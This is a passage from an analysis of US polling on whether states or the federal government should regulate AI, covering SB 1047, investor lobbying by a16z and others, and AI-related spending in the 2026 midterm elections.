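The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) added a middle option in June 2026, in a web-panel survey of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 50 percent said states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20 percent simply wanted states to set their own regulations, 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating, and 14 percent were not sure.

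The middle option probably drew people from both sides. In January, when AIPI offered only "allowed" and "not allowed", 52 percent chose the first and 33 percent the second. With the middle option added, those shares fell to 20 and 16 percent. The January poll covered only contested districts, so the comparison is rough, but drops this large are more likely to come from the new option than from people changing their minds.

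The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds the 50 percent to the 20 and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could equally add the 50 to the 16 and conclude that 66 percent would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts. The poll doesn't show which reading is right, because the middle option doesn't specify whether the federal law would be a floor or a ceiling. It is still evidence against public support for the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped the states before Congress had passed anything.

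AIPI also calls preemption the weakest proposal in the survey, but even fewer respondents, 8 percent, chose to leave AI companies unregulated when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Any ranking of the two is doubtful, though, because that question had two substantive options and the one on states had three.

Other polls in 2026 dealt with particular laws. In May, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft preemption bill, Public Policy Polling surveyed their home districts for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent in Obernolte's California district and 63 percent in Trahan's Massachusetts district opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic AI risks. Few people favor "weakening" a protection when a pollster uses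 that word, and preemption's supporters would describe the bill as replacing a patchwork. The result in Obernolte's district is still notable because he is a Republican and a clear majority there was opposed.

Voters also tend to like a state AI law when a pollster describes it. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported in July that 75 percent of Massachusetts voters supported a state bill that would, among other measures, require large developers to write safety frameworks. Anthropic, which has favored more regulation than most of its competitors, paid for that poll. In October, the Republican firm Inquire tested ten AI safety measures in Iowa and Ohio, and every one had at least 73 percent support, according to *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc 2026). But support for a rule doesn't show which level of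 government voters want to write it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked about that earlier but did not repeat the question in its June and July survey, in which 68 percent of respondents said government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Where the parties agree

The table shows the answers by party. The first number in each pair is the percentage who sided with the states, and the second is the percentage who wanted to block state laws or put the federal government in charge.

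| Question | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block states through a military bill? (Institute for Family Studies, November 2025) | 57–19 | 70–14 (Harris voters) | Not reported | 43–25 (Trump voters) |
| Should states be allowed to make AI laws? (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 52–35 | 57–30 | 54–34 | 47–41 |
| Should states be allowed to set AI rules? (AI Policy Institute, January 2026) | 52–33 | 60–29 | 52–28 | 45–41 |
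| States as well, or only the federal government? (AI Policy Institute, January 2026) | 49–37 | 57–32 | 47–35 | 42–45 |
| Federal floor or ceiling? (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 53–34 | 61–24 | 60–30 | 38–46 |
| Can states add to a federal standard with transparency rules? (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 56–31 | 64–22 | 59–30 | 44–40 |
| Should states or the federal government lead? (Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026) | 15–52 | 15–57 | 21–48 | 15–48 |

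More people in each party wanted the federal government to lead than wanted the states to, and TechNet found a similar preference for one national policy among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But no party favored simply blocking the states. Republicans opposed this by 19 points in Echelon's poll, and Trump voters by 18 in YouGov's second poll. The Republican leads of six and four points in the Demand Progress and AIPI polls are much weaker evidence, because only about a third of each sample was Republican and the margin of error on either lead is therefore roughly eight points.

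Republicans were divided when the alternative to state laws was a federal law. They preferred a federal ceiling to a federal floor by 46% to 38%, but on the next question they sided with the states by 44% to 40%. In AIPI's January poll they leaned toward federal control by 45% to 42%. None of these leads is larger than its margin of error, so Republicans were probably about evenly split on whether states should be able to go beyond a federal standard.

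Party labels may have mattered too. Before asking about a floor and a ceiling, Demand Progress told respondents that Republicans wanted preemption in the defense bill and Democrats opposed it, and gave each party's argument. Republicans then sided with their party by 44 to 32. That same month, Trump voters had opposed the idea by 43 to 25 when YouGov described it without mentioning a party. The arguments could explain some of this difference, but many Republican voters probably had no firm view and followed their party once they knew where it stood. Democrats moved the other way. They first favored letting states regulate by 57 to 30, and after reading that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, they wanted their leaders to oppose it by 71 to 14.

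Independents answered much as Democrats did, preferring a federal floor, which states could exceed, to a ceiling, which they could not, by 60 to 30. Because of their answers, a clear majority of the whole sample preferred a floor, even though Republicans leaned toward a ceiling.

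## How far investors stood from voters of both parties

Leading technology investors fought SB 1047 in 2024 and then campaigned for a federal law that would override state AI laws. They differed most from voters on binding safety rules, which majorities of both parties supported. The gap was smallest on a single national standard, which nearly half of Republicans favored even if it stopped states from going further.

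### The campaign against SB 1047

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the investors' opposition. It had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups, push developers out of California and weaken the United States as Chinese companies were catching up. It also called the bill vague, unfair to open-source developers and an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce.

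The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning (further training), but it had weaker evidence for its other claims about start-ups. It wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent over $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much, not that they had spent it on one model. It also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but those models had used that much computing for their entire training, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning.

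Wiener's amendments two weeks later removed two provisions the letter had opposed, the perjury penalty and the new regulator. By the end of August, a16z had still hired a lobbyist to press Newsom for a veto, according to The American Prospect. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, hired its own lobbyist in California for the first time. More than 140 founders had signed its June letter warning that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). In September, NVCA (2024), the national venture capital trade association, also asked for a veto and predicted that investment would move to other technology hubs.

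The investors said they were defending small companies, but they also had money in large ones. Both a16z and Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI, and a16z's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company. OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill.

Some founders disagreed with these investors. Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in late August, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. Anthropic did not quite endorse the bill, but wrote that the amended version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The evidence on investors' views comes from letters and lobbying by prominent firms rather than a representative survey, and investors who liked the bill had less reason to organize. It is therefore possible to describe the gap between investors and voters, but not to measure its size.

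Newsom vetoed the bill, as the investors wanted, but for a nearly opposite reason. They feared that the bill's threshold would cover too many companies, while Newsom objected that it would leave out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

### From one state bill to all state AI laws

After the veto, a16z partner Martin Casado said he no longer wanted to drive the debate (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that state-by-state rules burden start-ups and that regulators should stay away from model development. In June 2025, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) listed Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the moratorium's supporters.

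In late 2025, a16z published its own plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which would leave the states more power than the moratorium would have. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and states would police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. This would rule out a state bill like SB 1047, which would have regulated development. When the plan came out, nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against curbs on state AI laws, The Daily Upside reported in *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

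The plan offered little to replace such a law. It suggested that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, but did not propose requiring models to pass before release. Developers of powerful models would have to disclose basic facts about each model: who built it, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports, and its terms of use.

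Investors also helped fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The network supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million on the midterms.

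Investors got more of what they wanted from the governor and the president than from legislators. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers of the California legislature had passed it, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws after Congress had twice failed to pass a law preempting them.

### The investors' arguments and the closest polls

Investors' first argument was that strict rules would drive companies away. AIPI tested a version of it in a July 2024 poll of Californians. Respondents chose between the view that California should lead on regulating AI because it is a center of innovation and the view that overly harsh rules could push companies out. They preferred that the state lead by 57 to 16 percent, according to crosstabs hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

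A voter can want California to lead without wanting harsh rules, so the options are not opposites. The nine-point lead among Republicans is also well within the margin of error for such a small subgroup. A poll cannot show whether companies would leave. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea of an exodus was absurd, but they spoke anonymously and had no say over where their employers were based.

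The investors' second argument, that only Washington should regulate AI development, had much more support among voters. TechNet found that most voters in both parties preferred one national policy to 50 state ones, and Republicans were about evenly split on whether states could add to federal rules. But Andreessen had also backed the moratorium, which more voters in both parties opposed than supported.

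Trust may explain part of the party difference. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported Pew Research Center surveys of a randomly recruited panel. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans had just regained the White House, so some of that gap may reflect who was in power. In June, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither question mentioned SB 1047 or the moratorium, so the results give context for the other polls but don't measure support for either proposal.

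The third argument was that regulation would make America lose its lead over China. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, a March 2025 survey, 80 percent of Republicans, 61 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats thought that lead was worth protecting. But 62 percent of voters also preferred strict rules, even if they slowed innovation, while 20 percent preferred fewer rules and more risk.

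Gallup found the same combination in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

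Gallup's wording favored regulation in two ways. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests keeping something that already works, and combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. It didn't specify which rules or how much they would slow AI development. TIME reported that in an AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, 75 percent of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. That wording was also slanted, since it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists.

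Republicans were more divided when a pollster stated a drawback of safety measures. In October 2026 the Republican firm Inquire asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio to choose between passing "reasonable" safety measures, even if America was not always first, and putting innovation first with fewer rules. Stanciuc reported that 67 percent in each state chose safety. Republicans chose it by 50 to 39 percent in Iowa and 56 to 38 percent in Ohio, though the Iowa lead could be due to chance in a subgroup that size.

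For each argument, the table gives the closest national or Californian result. Where there are two numbers, the second is the share who sided with investors.

| Investors' argument | Choice in the poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules drive companies away | California leads on regulation, or avoids harsh rules (AI Policy Institute, July 2024) | 57–16 | 71–11 | 48–14 | 38–29 |
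| Only Washington should act | States may regulate too, or only the federal government (AI Policy Institute, January 2026) | 49–37 | 57–32 | 47–35 | 42–45 |
| Regulation loses the race with China | Keep safety rules even if slower, or develop as fast as possible (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 80–9 | 88 for rules | 79 for rules | 79 for rules |

### What voters chose after hearing both sides

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, is a better test of whether the investors' case would change minds. In it, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels read background material, then five arguments for and five against a proposed federal rule. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. The rule would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before use.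 The government or an independent tester it had approved would run the test.

Sixty percent of respondents found the argument that such caution would hurt innovation convincing, and 69 percent said the same of the argument that it would give federal bureaucrats too much power. Republicans found all five arguments against the rule more convincing than Democrats did. Even so, 79 percent of respondents favored the rule, including 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents. They seem to have thought regulation was worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

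The 79 percent includes some reluctant supporters, because the final question offered only "favor" and "oppose". On a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable", 70 percent of respondents rated the rule above 5 and 15 percent rated it exactly 5.

The investors were furthest from voters on the Maryland rule, which would keep a program off the market until it passed a test. a16z's plan asked developers mainly for basic disclosures. The rule was also stricter than SB 1047, which let developers carry out their own tests, but it covered different dangers from the bill. Someone who wants lending software tested for bias may have no opinion on whether a chatbot could help build a biological weapon. The survey also asked about federal rules, not state ones.

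### The people who work in technology

AIPI's July 2024 poll also found that 64 percent of Californians who worked in technology supported SB 1047 and 17 percent opposed it. AIPI put these workers in its headline, but its crosstabs don't give their number. The other results allow an estimate. The proposed Frontier Model Division had the support of 71 percent of tech workers, 51 percent of everyone else and 53 percent overall. If tech workers made up a share *f* of the weighted sample, then

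71*f* + 51(1 − *f*) = 53

so *f* is about 0.1, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from 5 to 15 percent. A tenth of the poll's effective sample of 355 is about 36 people, which puts the margin of error on the 64 percent at around 16 points.

More tech workers probably supported the bill than opposed it, since a 47-point lead is too large to be due to chance. But the poll cannot show that they liked it more than other Californians, 58 percent of whom supported it. "Works in tech" also covers far more people than AI developers, and the result does not measure investors' views. It suggests that a16z and Y Combinator did not represent the views of the whole industry.

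### Whether it mattered in the 2026 midterms

Voters can disagree with investors on an issue without basing their vote on it. In September 2026, a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had run for Congress on AI safety, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. AI came last among 13 issues they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). This result is more believable because the sponsor is unlikely to have wanted it.

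NBC's exit poll seems to contradict this. Gage (2026) reported in *The AI factions* that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But NBC asked people to rate one topic, not to rank it against 12 others, and the topic included data centers, which had become a major local issue. A voter angry about a nearby data center may have no view on safety tests or preemption. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

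The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, who had co-written the state's frontier AI law. Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost, but the investors gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised not to take cues from either side.

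In November, Leading the Future won mostly in safe seats. It spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counted three competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim counted only the one in South Carolina. Public First, the main pro-safety network, got much of its money from Anthropic. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, but its Democrats won, including Wiener, who took a House seat in San Francisco.

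Party explains these results better than the issue of AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans lost whether their money came from investors or from safety advocates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had strongly pro-AI records, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

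In the election, wealthy investors faced well-funded groups as well as public opposition. By Gage's count, groups on the investors' side spent $27.9 million, while pro-safety groups and others critical of the industry spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left and promised to return in 2028. Hashim expected members of Congress to fear its money less after the defeat in South Carolina.
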